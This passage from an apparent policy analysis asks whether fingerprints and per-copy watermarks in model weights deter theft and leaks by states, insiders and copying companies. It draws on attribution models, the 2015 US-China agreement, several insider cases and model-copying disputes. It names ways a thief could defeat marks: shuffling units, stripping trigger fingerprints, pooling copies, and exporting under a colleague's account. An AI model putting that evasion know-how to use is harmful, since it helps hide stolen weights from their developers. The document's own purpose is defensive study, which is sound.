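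Nye also distinguishes three audiences for attribution. The victim's government wants high confidence before it acts, but can use secret intelligence to get it. The attacker knows what it did but can't be sure how much the victim knows. The public may need convincing that retaliation is fair. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the US government at first avoided fully explaining why it blamed North Korea, and many technical experts doubted the claim. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source.

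A fingerprint match is most useful for persuading the public, because outsiders can check it themselves. It would do less to persuade a government that already had good intelligence. The attacker might still be surprised to learn that the developer could recognise an altered copy.

### When better attribution deters less

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several potential attackers. The defender sees an ambiguous signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It can miss an attack, respond to a false alarm or blame the wrong attacker.

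In the model, an attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the harm from retaliation multiplied by how much the attack raises the chance of retaliation. The increase matters because a state may be punished for something it didn't do. If a state would face sanctions 30 per cent of the time when innocent and 40 per cent of the time after a theft, only the extra 10 points discourage it from stealing. Reducing false alarms therefore always improves deterrence in this model.

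Fingerprints could help by widening the gap between a guilty state's risk and an innocent one's. If a reliable test of lineage cut an innocent state's risk to 10 per cent and left a guilty state's at 40 per cent, the gap would triple to 30 points. The test would have to be able to clear a suspect, as an intrinsic test on published weights might. A missing trigger fingerprint doesn't clear anyone, because a thief may have removed it.

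If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more as well. Baliga and colleagues cite Russia's attempt to pass off its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics as the work of North Korea, which was already a prime suspect. A state that wanted to steal American model weights might similarly count on investigators suspecting China.

Some improvements in attribution can make deterrence worse. In one example, American investigators discover code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding that code in an attack shows that North Korea was responsible. But if an attack comes from North Korean servers without the code, the investigators now have a reason to doubt that North Korea did it.

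The numerical version has one attacker. At first, an ambiguous alarm sounds in three out of four attacks, and one time in four when nobody has attacked. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure, and the attacker strikes in a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then learns to find the code in a quarter of attacks, which leaves half of them with only the ambiguous alarm. The alarm is now weaker evidence of an attack. The defender retaliates after it one time in three instead of two in three, and the attacker strikes in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

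A trigger fingerprint could backfire in the same way, leaving a thief who removes it safer than if the developer had never planted one. Suppose intelligence makes a government 80 per cent sure that a foreign service runs on stolen weights, and the government acts only when it is at least 75 per cent sure. If the fingerprint survives in half of stolen copies and a test finds nothing, the government's confidence falls to 67 per cent and it does not act, though it would have acted without the test.

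Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who is behind them. In another example, Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked, and one kind of signal points clearly to Saudi Arabia. Iran then starts to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but many of them produce the same signal. Iran can no longer be sure enough to retaliate when it sees that signal, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. The signal that used to point to Israel then becomes too ambiguous as well, and Iran stops retaliating altogether.

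A fingerprint match that shows weights were stolen, but not who stole them, could have a similar effect. If one state's hackers began selling stolen weights to companies in another state, a match at one of those companies would become weaker evidence that the company's own government was behind the theft.

These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and that the defender decides whether to retaliate only after seeing it. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. For example, a government could commit to acting on strong intelligence even when a fingerprint test finds nothing. Their model also assumes that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, which is often uncertain in cases of espionage.

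### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

The closest thing to a historical test is an agreement on trade-secret theft. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly support anyone who did. The United States had charged the five Chinese army officers in May 2014. CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* reports that press leaks in the weeks before Xi's visit suggested the White House was considering sanctions on Chinese people or organisations that benefited from cyber theft, and concludes that the threat seemed to have worked.

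The main public data on what happened next come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organisations. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), break-ins peaked at just over 70 a month in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 a month by the start of September 2015.

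The agreement cannot have caused that decline, because it came afterwards. The indictment might have contributed, since the decline began in mid-2014. Public exposure alone did not have such a quick effect. The security firm Mandiant linked the hacking to a Chinese army unit in February 2013, but activity peaked seven months later.

FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, mostly through its customers. Its count also included government victims, although the agreement covered only commercial theft. The decline was probably still real, since the heads of the NSA and the CIA also reported fewer attacks from China. FireEye also had a financial interest in frequent attacks, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity when they announced in August 2016 that they would lay off about a tenth of its staff.

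It is harder to establish why the break-ins declined. Nye thinks the public accusations and the threat of sanctions seem to have changed China's behaviour, though he is more confident that they changed its official position, since China had previously refused to treat commercial espionage as a separate category. If he is right, attribution can restrain a powerful state when it comes with a credible threat of punishment.

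In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016) doubts that the United States coerced China, because the costs it imposed or threatened were not heavy. He suggests that Xi learned from American disclosures what some of his own units were doing, when he wanted to centralise control of hacking and fight corruption. By this account, a fingerprint match might help a leader restrain thieves he had not sent, but would not deter him from ordering a theft himself.

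James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gave attribution an even smaller role. He told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption. Some of the hackers may have been selling secrets on the side without their superiors' permission.

Others told the magazine that the hackers had become quieter and more selective. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute described a shift from gathering everything within reach to more precise theft. If this change explains much of the decline, exposure may have taught the hackers to hide. Thieves who learned that developers could recognise stolen weights might similarly hide them.

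The evidence cannot separate these explanations, and several could be true at once. FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and described the agreement as one point among changes already under way for years. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

Experts later disagreed about whether China was keeping its promise. In April 2018 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, found fairly limited evidence of obvious violations but added that ambiguities in the rule made violations hard to prove (CNAS 2018). The US Trade Representative's office claimed that spring that China had broken the agreement, Charlie Mitchell reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (2018). Lewis disagreed, saying in Mitchell's *CSIS' Lewis*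 (2018) that most people thought the agreement was holding.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the US-China cyber agreement. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) reports that he thought China's behaviour had worsened over the past year. But Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal* (2018) reports that he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. At best, then, American pressure reduced one kind of theft for a few years.

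### Espionage that governments tolerate

The agreement did not cover political and military spying, which the United States also does. A Chinese military laboratory that stole weights for weapons research could therefore argue that it had not broken the agreement. FireEye often saw hackers take data with military, security and commercial uses, such as navigation technology, and could not tell which use they intended without seeing what they did with it. The same problem would arise with a frontier model, which also has all three uses.

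Governments may also hold back from acting even when they know the culprit. The British defence think tank RUSI describes a recurring pattern in which officials are confident who was responsible but delay, dilute or quietly abandon a public accusation. Victims may not press governments to act. Nye notes that some companies consider it cheaper to absorb the loss of their secrets than to risk reprisals. Even after the public accusations over distillation in 2026, the threatened sanctions were slow to follow.

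The gain from a frontier model might also exceed any likely penalty. If a state valued the model at $10 billion, a 1.5 per cent chance of punishment would deter it only if the punishment cost it about $667 billion. That would mean cutting off much of a large economy's trade, which would be so expensive for the country imposing the penalty that no government is likely to do it over a stolen model. A state might value the model even more highly if it thought advanced AI would decide its military position.

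The people who order a theft may not bear the consequences. An intelligence agency might get the credit for stealing a model while exporters suffer the sanctions. Nye points out that different parts of a government can see the same risk very differently, citing Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry.

A state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from new ones. North Korea, which trades little with the rest of the world, would probably be harder to deter than China. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, Hurel and Mott advise tailoring deterrence to each adversary, and these differences support their advice.

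### Deterring open use

Marks are more likely to influence what a state does with a stolen model than whether it steals one, because some uses are far more likely to expose the theft. The table gives invented estimates for four uses, again assuming that investigators name the culprit 60 per cent of the time and that a named culprit faces consequences half the time.

| Use of the stolen model | Chance that it surfaces | Chance that the developer recognises it | Chance of punishment | Punishment needed, as a multiple of the gain from that use |
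|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private research | 1% | 50% | 0.15% | 667 |
| Sale to a few buyers | 20% | 50% | 3% | 33 |
| Selling access to customers | 90% | 30% | 8.1% | 12 |
| Publishing the weights | 100% | 80% | 24% | 4 |

The recognition figures allow for services that suppress trigger fingerprints and for intrinsic tests on published weights.

The state also gains less from publishing the model than from using it privately. In the earlier example, the state valued private use at $100 million and publication at another $20 million. A penalty of about $83 million would deter it from publishing, but deterring private use would take a penalty of about $67 billion. A state that can choose how to use the model will therefore probably keep it private, so the first example's 10 per cent chance of the model surfacing is too high an estimate for such a state.

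The mark then works a little like denial, because it takes away the extra $20 million. That would stop the theft only if its costs and risks totaled between $100 million and $120 million. RAND's OC4 attackers, who include many state-sponsored groups, spend up to $10 million on an operation, so the theft would usually still be worthwhile.

Another advantage of penalties aimed at use is that they don't require anyone to identify the thief. Nye mentions proposals to let victims sue foreign companies that benefit from stolen trade secrets, and to bar imports of goods made with them. An import ban might not cover an AI service delivered over the internet, but a government could restrict such a service in a similar way. If a match were enough to trigger the restriction, the calculation would no longer include the 60 per cent chance of naming the culprit. The punishment needed to deter a state from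 selling access would then fall from about 12 times the gain to about seven times.

Marks can also make stolen weights harder to sell, because the buyer takes on the risk that the developer will recognise the model. For example, a company might pay $50 million for a model it could offer to customers, but only $10 million for one it had to hide. Buyers who want the model only for secret work would worry less about this, so a state selling to another country's intelligence service might get close to the full price.

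A state can avoid much of the risk of being identified by publishing another model trained on the stolen model's answers. Marks may therefore discourage a state from releasing the stolen weights but not from releasing some of the model's capabilities in this way. Evidence that marks discourage open use would also be hard to find, because outsiders could not distinguish a state that kept a stolen model private for fear of recognition from one that had never planned to release it.

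### Who benefits if a stolen model stays hidden

If a state keeps a stolen model secret instead of publishing it, the developer benefits because nobody can use the model to undercut its prices, and rival companies don't have to compete with a free model. The public also benefits if the model could help people hack computers or make weapons. A secret laboratory may still misuse it, but anyone can download published weights, and the developer can't recall them.

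The thief also benefits from secrecy. Its researchers can use a model that competitors in other countries lack, and it avoids the diplomatic consequences of being discovered. The developer's government benefits much less, because a foreign military can still use the model, which may be what that government feared most.

A mark that discourages open use of a stolen model can make theft for private use safer for the thief. If fear of marks lowers a stolen model's chance of surfacing from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of punishment in the first example falls from 1.5 to 0.15 per cent. The developer also loses its best chance of learning about the theft, so it may leave the same weakness open for the next thief. People who would have used a free copy lose access to it.

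## Whether marked copies deter insiders

An employee who posts a company's weights online is much easier to catch than a foreign intelligence service. Investigators can start with a list of people who had access to the file, and most of them live where the police can arrest them. The leaked model is also easy to find, because the leaker usually wants the public to have it. A mark that differs from copy to copy can shorten the list of suspects, but only if the suspects received different copies.

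### Giving each holder a different copy

Suppose a developer lets five companies run its model on their own servers, and records which signature it wrote into each company's copy. If the model later appears online, the developer reads the signature in the leaked file and looks for the closest match in its records.

Leakers may compress a model so that ordinary computers can run it. If the compression only rounds the weights, the model's internal units stay in the same order, so a signature encoded in that order should survive unless the leaker also shuffles the units.

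| Holder | What the holder usually has | What a per-copy mark could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or early-access partner that runs the model itself | Its own file | The company |
| Contractor that tests or adapts the model | Its own file, if the developer sends one | The contractor |
| Employee working on the developer's servers | The same file as colleagues | The servers |
| Employee who exports a file | A separate copy, if the export software marks it | The account that made the export |

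Per-copy marks are best suited to copies given to customers, partners and contractors. Even if a mark identifies only the company that received the copy, that company has signed a contract and has money to lose, so it has a reason to restrict which of its staff can copy the file and to find any who leak it.

### Holders who pool their copies

Nasery and colleagues give each trigger fingerprint to a random subset of the copies, which protects against small groups of colluders but not large ones.

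Suppose a developer creates 2,048 fingerprints and gives each copy a random half of them. Three holders pool their copies and remove every fingerprint that is not in all three. About 256 fingerprints remain, and each colluder's original copy contained all of them. An innocent holder's copy would contain about 128, give or take 8, so the developer is very unlikely to accuse the wrong person.

With eight colluders, only about eight fingerprints remain. Each innocent holder has a 1 in 256 chance of having all eight. If the developer issued 2,048 copies, about eight innocent holders would match the leaked model as closely as the colluders do.

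Eight employees are unlikely to conspire, but one employee could get eight different copies by exporting the model eight times. The developer can prevent this by giving the same person the same fingerprints every time.

### Staff who share one file

Employees usually work with a single checkpoint on shared servers. If 50 people can read that file, a mark in it shows that the leak came from those servers but leaves all 50 as suspects.

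The developer would have to route every copy leaving secure storage through software that writes a signature and records the account, machine and time. Reordering the units of a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take about 16 minutes at the speed Fernandez and colleagues measured, if the time grows in proportion to size. That delay is tolerable for an occasional export.

Reordering also makes research harder. Someone studying what a particular unit does would find it in a different position in each copy. Anyone who resumed training would have to reorder the training software's saved records to match. Some administrators could bypass the system by reading the unmarked original, and they are among the insiders the developer most needs to worry about.

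Marking each session is harder still, because staff often use a model that is already running on a cluster, and loading a separate copy for every person would take far too much memory. The developer could instead mark the copy on each group of servers and change the mark every hour, much as Brown and colleagues propose recording where and when a copy was running. Investigators could use the mark to identify the servers and the hour, though not the person directly. Login records could then narrow the suspects, for example from 50 administrators to the two who had logged in to those servers during that hour.

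Software that marks an export would also log it, so the developer may already know who took a copy. The mark is most useful when several people had good reasons to export the same model and only one of them leaked it.

### The leak of a Mistral model

Mistral's leaked model, miqu-1-70b, was a marked copy. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that after the model was uploaded to Hugging Face, people suspected a connection to Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then described it as a compressed and "watermarked" version of an old model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer (also reported in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*).

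Neither report explains how Mistral traced the leak, so the public evidence does not establish that Mistral used the watermark to do so. The watermark may have identified the customer, but Mensch said Mistral had made the model for "a few selected customers", so the company could have asked them. The employee may also have admitted to the leak. And if every customer's copy had the same watermark, it could have confirmed only that the model was Mistral's.

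The Mistral leak doesn't show whether the employee knew about the watermark, which could not have deterred someone unaware of it. A warning would probably work best on a leaker like this one, an enthusiast with little to gain. But Mistral's public response was mild. According to VentureBeat, its CEO, Arthur Mensch, appears to have commented on the upload that the poster "might consider attribution", without demanding its removal. Mistral may have penalised the customer privately, but other potential leakers would not have seen that.

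### The odds for someone who leaks in public

Suppose someone at a partner company is considering publishing a model copy that has its own mark. They expect a 95 per cent chance that the developer finds the file, an 80 per cent chance that the mark survives, a 90 per cent chance that investigators then name them, and a 90 per cent chance that they are punished if named. The combined chance of punishment is about 0.62, so a penalty about 1.6 times as large as the gain is enough to deter the leak. In the first example of a state thief, the penalty had to be 67 times as large as the gain.

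The table changes one of these invented estimates at a time.

| Change | Chance of punishment | Punishment needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 1.6 |
| Fifty people shared the copy, and investigators name the culprit 30% of the time | 21% | 4.9 |
| The leaker goes abroad first, and a named culprit faces punishment 20% of the time | 14% | 7.3 |
| The leaker knows how the mark works, and it survives 10% of the time | 7.7% | 13 |
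| The insider gives the file to a state, and it surfaces 1% of the time | 0.65% | 154 |

The mark's value is only what it adds to other evidence. Suppose logs and interviews alone would identify the leaker in 70 per cent of public leaks, which makes the chance of punishment 63 per cent. The mark alone would identify the leaker in 68 per cent (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the mark is independent of the other evidence, using both raises the chance of punishment to 81 per cent, a gain of about 18 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the earlier example of a state. The gain would be smaller if the mark mostly identified people whom the logs and interviews would have identified anyway.

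### Certainty and severity

In these calculations, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. If insiders respond in the same way, the calculations understate how much a per-copy mark deters them and overstate the effect of a longer maximum sentence.

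Much of that evidence comes from policing and sentencing for common crimes, which happen often enough for researchers to compare rates. Thefts of model weights are too rare for that. Suppose insiders at AI companies would steal weights once a year on average without marking, and marking halves that rate. Over five years, the companies would expect two or three thefts instead of five. But even if marking had no effect, there would be a one in eight chance of two or fewer thefts, so a low count would be weak evidence that marking deters insiders.

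Insiders also differ from the people in most of those studies. They may plan for months and know how the company monitors its staff.

### Three investigations that did not depend on a mark

Other insider cases show how far investigators can get with ordinary evidence. None of the three below involved stolen weights.

| Case | What the person took or tried to take | What identified the person | Could a per-copy mark have helped? |
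|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Winner, 2017 | A printed intelligence report | Print records and emails | Yes, by distinguishing six printouts |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Documents on AI chips and software | Upload records, a public presentation and video | Probably not before Google began investigating |
| OpenAI engineer, 2026 (allegations) | Recordings of meetings | Video, records of searches and a second device | No, because no file had leaked |

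Winner was a contractor at a US government agency. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), a news outlet showed the agency a document that looked folded or creased, suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency found that six people had printed the document. An audit of their desk computers showed that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet, according to the affidavit as quoted in Nextgov's *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner* (2017).

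The outlet had contacted the agency on 30 May, and the agency told the FBI on 1 June. Two days later, Winner admitted to an agent that she had printed the report and deliberately removed it. A different mark on each printout could have identified her without the emails, but the print records had already narrowed the list to six people.

The case of Ding, a software engineer at Google, is closer to a theft of weights. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He first copied their contents into a notes app and converted them to another format, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During this period, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares.

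Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of his own company, Zhisuan, at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began.

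A per-copy mark would not have shortened that delay, because the files were in Ding's private account, where Google couldn't test them. Google already logged file transfers, so it had evidence of the theft long before anyone looked at it. Nearly a year of uploads without a response may also have led Ding to think he was unlikely to be caught.

A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge overturned the espionage convictions in August. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the evidence showed he had taken the files but not that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. A per-copy mark would not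 have helped prove that intent or knowledge either, because it contains no information about motive.

Linwei Ding's sentence was light compared with the maximum of 10 years for each count of trade-secret theft, given in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that he received one day less than 12 months, and that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. The Justice Department is appealing the decision on the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

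In October the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, along with an investor called MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. AP quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, which is the wording of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The government could therefore penalise companies connected to an insider without using a fingerprint, and without proving in court that he had meant to help China.

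The OpenAI case is at an early stage, and no plea from the engineer has been reported. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the device was installed, but that other cameras had recorded the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times that month.

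According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, prosecutors also cite questions about how to build and hide such a device, sent from a chatbot account associated with his spouse. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and looked behind the television. Security staff found a similar recorder that day in a bag containing his identification. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

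These cases probably make ordinary methods look better than they are, because they leave out any insiders whom investigators never identified. The agency learned of Winner's leak only because the outlet showed it the document. Google might not have searched Ding's earlier activity if he had made no further upload or public presentation.

### Leakers who accept being caught

People who leak a model publicly are not paid for it, so weighing gain against loss does not explain their decisions well. Some may think that everyone should have the model, or that the public needs proof of what it can do. A more reliable mark will not stop someone who expects to go to prison and still considers the leak worthwhile. Some leakers may even name themselves, which makes the mark unnecessary.

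A mark could still discourage people who would help such a leaker. A colleague might lend a copy to a friend who promised to keep quiet, but refuse if the copy would identify the lender. To deter such colleagues, the developer would have to warn its staff about the marks, but the warning would also give a determined leaker a reason to look for an unmarked copy.

### Insiders who plan to leave

A mark helps only after the stolen model surfaces, and by then the insider may be abroad. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched for evidence on 6 January. In the OpenAI case, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents arrested the engineer on 9 October and that he had tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. A planned trip does not prove intent to flee, and no one has publicly alleged that a foreign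 government directed the engineer.

In both cases, investigators acted before the planned departure because the first evidence came from inside the company. If an insider copied a model on Monday, left the country on Friday and published the model six months later, a per-copy mark might identify the insider without leading to an arrest. The insider would still risk arrest when travelling and might lose property or unpaid shares in the United States. Those losses matter less to someone whom a foreign state has promised a home and an income.

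### Framing a colleague

A mark applied at export identifies the account that made the copy, but someone other than its owner may have been using the account. An insider who exports the weights with a colleague's stolen password gets a file with the colleague's mark in it.

A mark that traces a stolen model to an employee's account becomes weaker evidence against that employee once staff know about the marks, because careful thieves will use a colleague's account instead. If the share of thieves who do this rises from one in five to three in five, the chance that a mark points to the wrong employee rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

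Other evidence can correct the mistake. Investigators can check which device made the export, where the employee was and whether a camera recorded anyone at the machine. Suppose these records would fit a guilty employee 95 per cent of the time and a framed one 20 per cent of the time. When the records fit, they raise the probability of guilt from 80 to 95 per cent in the first case, and from 40 to 76 per cent in the second. A probability of 76 per cent would justify further investigation but not a conviction.

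Physical records can be wrong too. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identification card while Ding was in China to make it look as though Ding was in the office. The Justice Department alleges that surveillance footage revealed this.

Blaming the wrong employee also weakens deterrence, because employees have less reason to stay honest if they could lose their jobs over a colleague's theft anyway. Baliga and colleagues make the same argument about states. A developer can reduce the risk by treating a mark as a reason to examine an account, and by dismissing nobody until other evidence shows who used that account.

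### Transfers to a state

An insider who sells weights to a state depends on the buyer to keep them private. The state has its own reasons to do so, but it could publish the model, lose it to another thief or employ someone who defects. A per-copy mark could then lead investigators to the insider years after the sale.

Part of a stolen file might be enough to identify which copy was leaked. In the scheme by Fernandez and colleagues, each layer can hold eight bits, so one layer could distinguish up to 256 copies. A government that obtained one layer of the stolen model from a spy could compare it with the developer's list of marked copies and learn which account to examine. However, a careful intelligence service that stole a model might first shuffle its units to scramble the mark and protect its source.

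Suppose the insider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model will surface, and keeps the other estimates from the first example. The chance of punishment is then about 6.5 per cent. If the insider would accept $20 million to face certain punishment, and proportionally less for a smaller chance of it, the state can offset the risk by adding about $1.3 million to the payment. Banerjee put the possible price of stolen weights at $100 million or more, so the mark would add at most about 1.3 per cent to the cost of the theft.

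## Copying and licence disputes between companies

Nasery and colleagues give two uses for fingerprints: checking whether people who build on an open model credit it and follow its licence, and finding leaked copies of closed models. A company that copies a model for its own product has customers, a reputation and a legal address, so a fingerprint match may be enough to make it stop. On this view, fingerprints are mainly a commercial tool, and any value they have against states is an added benefit.

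Three public disputes allow a rough test of that view. They are easier cases than any theft because the original weights in each were free to download, so the only question was whether the accused had used them, not how the accused got them.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On 29 May 2024, Stanford undergraduates Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. It became one of the top five trending models on Hugging Face, according to ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024).

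A user soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The two had the same structure and configuration file, and much of the code differed only in variable names. They also shared special tokens that the Chinese team had invented. The user complained on the project's GitHub page. The developers deleted the complaint and hid the model, so the user published the evidence in a Hugging Face thread accusing the project of theft.

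The best evidence came from the Chinese team's reply in the same thread. The team had trained its model to read characters from bamboo slips more than 2,200 years old, using scans that it had labelled itself and never released. It tested several models based on Llama 3 on 1,000 of these scans. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time, while no other pair of models gave the same answer on any scan.

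Of 1,000 images, Llama3-V misread 236 and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have misread only about 46 of the same images. Some images are hard to read, which could explain part of the overlap. But both models read 752 images correctly, so about 118 of their 870 matching answers must have been identical mistakes, which the difficulty of the images doesn't explain.

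Although nobody had planted this feature as a mark, it worked like a trigger fingerprint because it depended on secret material that no independent developer could have used. The team also found that adding random noise to MiniCPM's weights gave a model with nearly identical results. It suspected that Llama3-V was such a copy, which would have been a crude attempt at disguise.

The two students apologised on 3 June, five days after the launch (Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024)). They did not admit to copying the weights themselves. They wrote that they had mainly promoted the model, had not known of the earlier work, and took full responsibility for failing to check the model's originality (quoted in Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model*). They said Aljadery had written the code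 and that they had lost contact with him. They removed the model, but people had already downloaded it several thousand times, so outsiders could still check the evidence.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts to process each token. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, copying the ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training that further.

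Their test uses an intrinsic fingerprint. Each layer of a model has four attention matrices, and the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each one. This produced four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. The group rescaled the curves to the same average and spread, then calculated the correlation between each Pangu curve and the matching Qwen curve, where 1 would mean identical shapes. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

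A second clue was the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*). The line shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is common and can be legitimate, but it is weak evidence about whether Huawei copied the weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had marked the copyright properly. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that Huawei was using Pangu to show that its own Ascend chips could support competitive AI, and a model derived from another company's would be weaker evidence of that.

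### How good the Pangu evidence is

Critics on Chinese forums objected that the standard deviation of the weights is not enough to establish copying. This was a fair criticism of the original paper, which compared twelve models, or 55 pairs excluding Pangu. Even if all those pairs had been unrelated and had scored below 0.927, the true rate of false matches could still have been about 5 per cent.

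The score may also rise for reasons other than copied weights. Correlations within the Qwen family ran from 0.4 to 0.9, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) finds that the test is less able to distinguish models from the same series, which share a design and training process. If Huawei had closely imitated Alibaba's published methods, that might explain some of the similarity.

The method performed better in later testing. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, ran it on a public benchmark, where it detected 99.2 per cent of related models at a false-match rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a match justifies a closer look but is not enough for an accusation on its own, since comparing a new model with 100 unrelated ones would be expected to produce about one false match.

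Zhang and Goldstein's own test produces a probability instead of a similarity score. Each model represents a token as a list of numbers. For the tokens that both models share, the test finds the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. If the models started from separate random weights, this rotation should be random. If one model was derived from the other, the rotation should leave each position in the list roughly where it was, or at most reorder the positions.

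For lists of n numbers with an alignment score of c (at most n), they estimate that the probability of so good a match between unrelated models is at most about n! × exp(−c²/2), where n! allows for every possible reordering. With 896 numbers per list, this limit exceeds 1 for scores below about 102, so those scores don't show copying. A model that they retrained with a different vocabulary scored 325.9, which puts the probability at about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. Chance is not worth considering at a probability that small, and the assumption that unrelated models have random rotations matters much more than the exact figure.

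They list Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin" and write that their method is not designed to make direct accusations.

The dispute has not been publicly resolved. The GitHub analysis was taken down, though copies survive, and Alibaba had not commented by 7 July 2025. A year later, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) noted that no neutral party had been able to rerun the analysis. Access to the weights can't have been the main obstacle, because both companies had published them. The dispute lacked an examiner whom both sides would accept and who had the power to ask for more than the finished model. Huawei's early checkpoints might have settled the question, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while an upcycled one starts with weights from an existing model.

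### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer found an internal model name referring to Kimi in responses from Cursor's service. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model, though both accounts may be right.

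Cursor confirmed it within days. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. A co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission a mistake and promised to give clearer credit in future.

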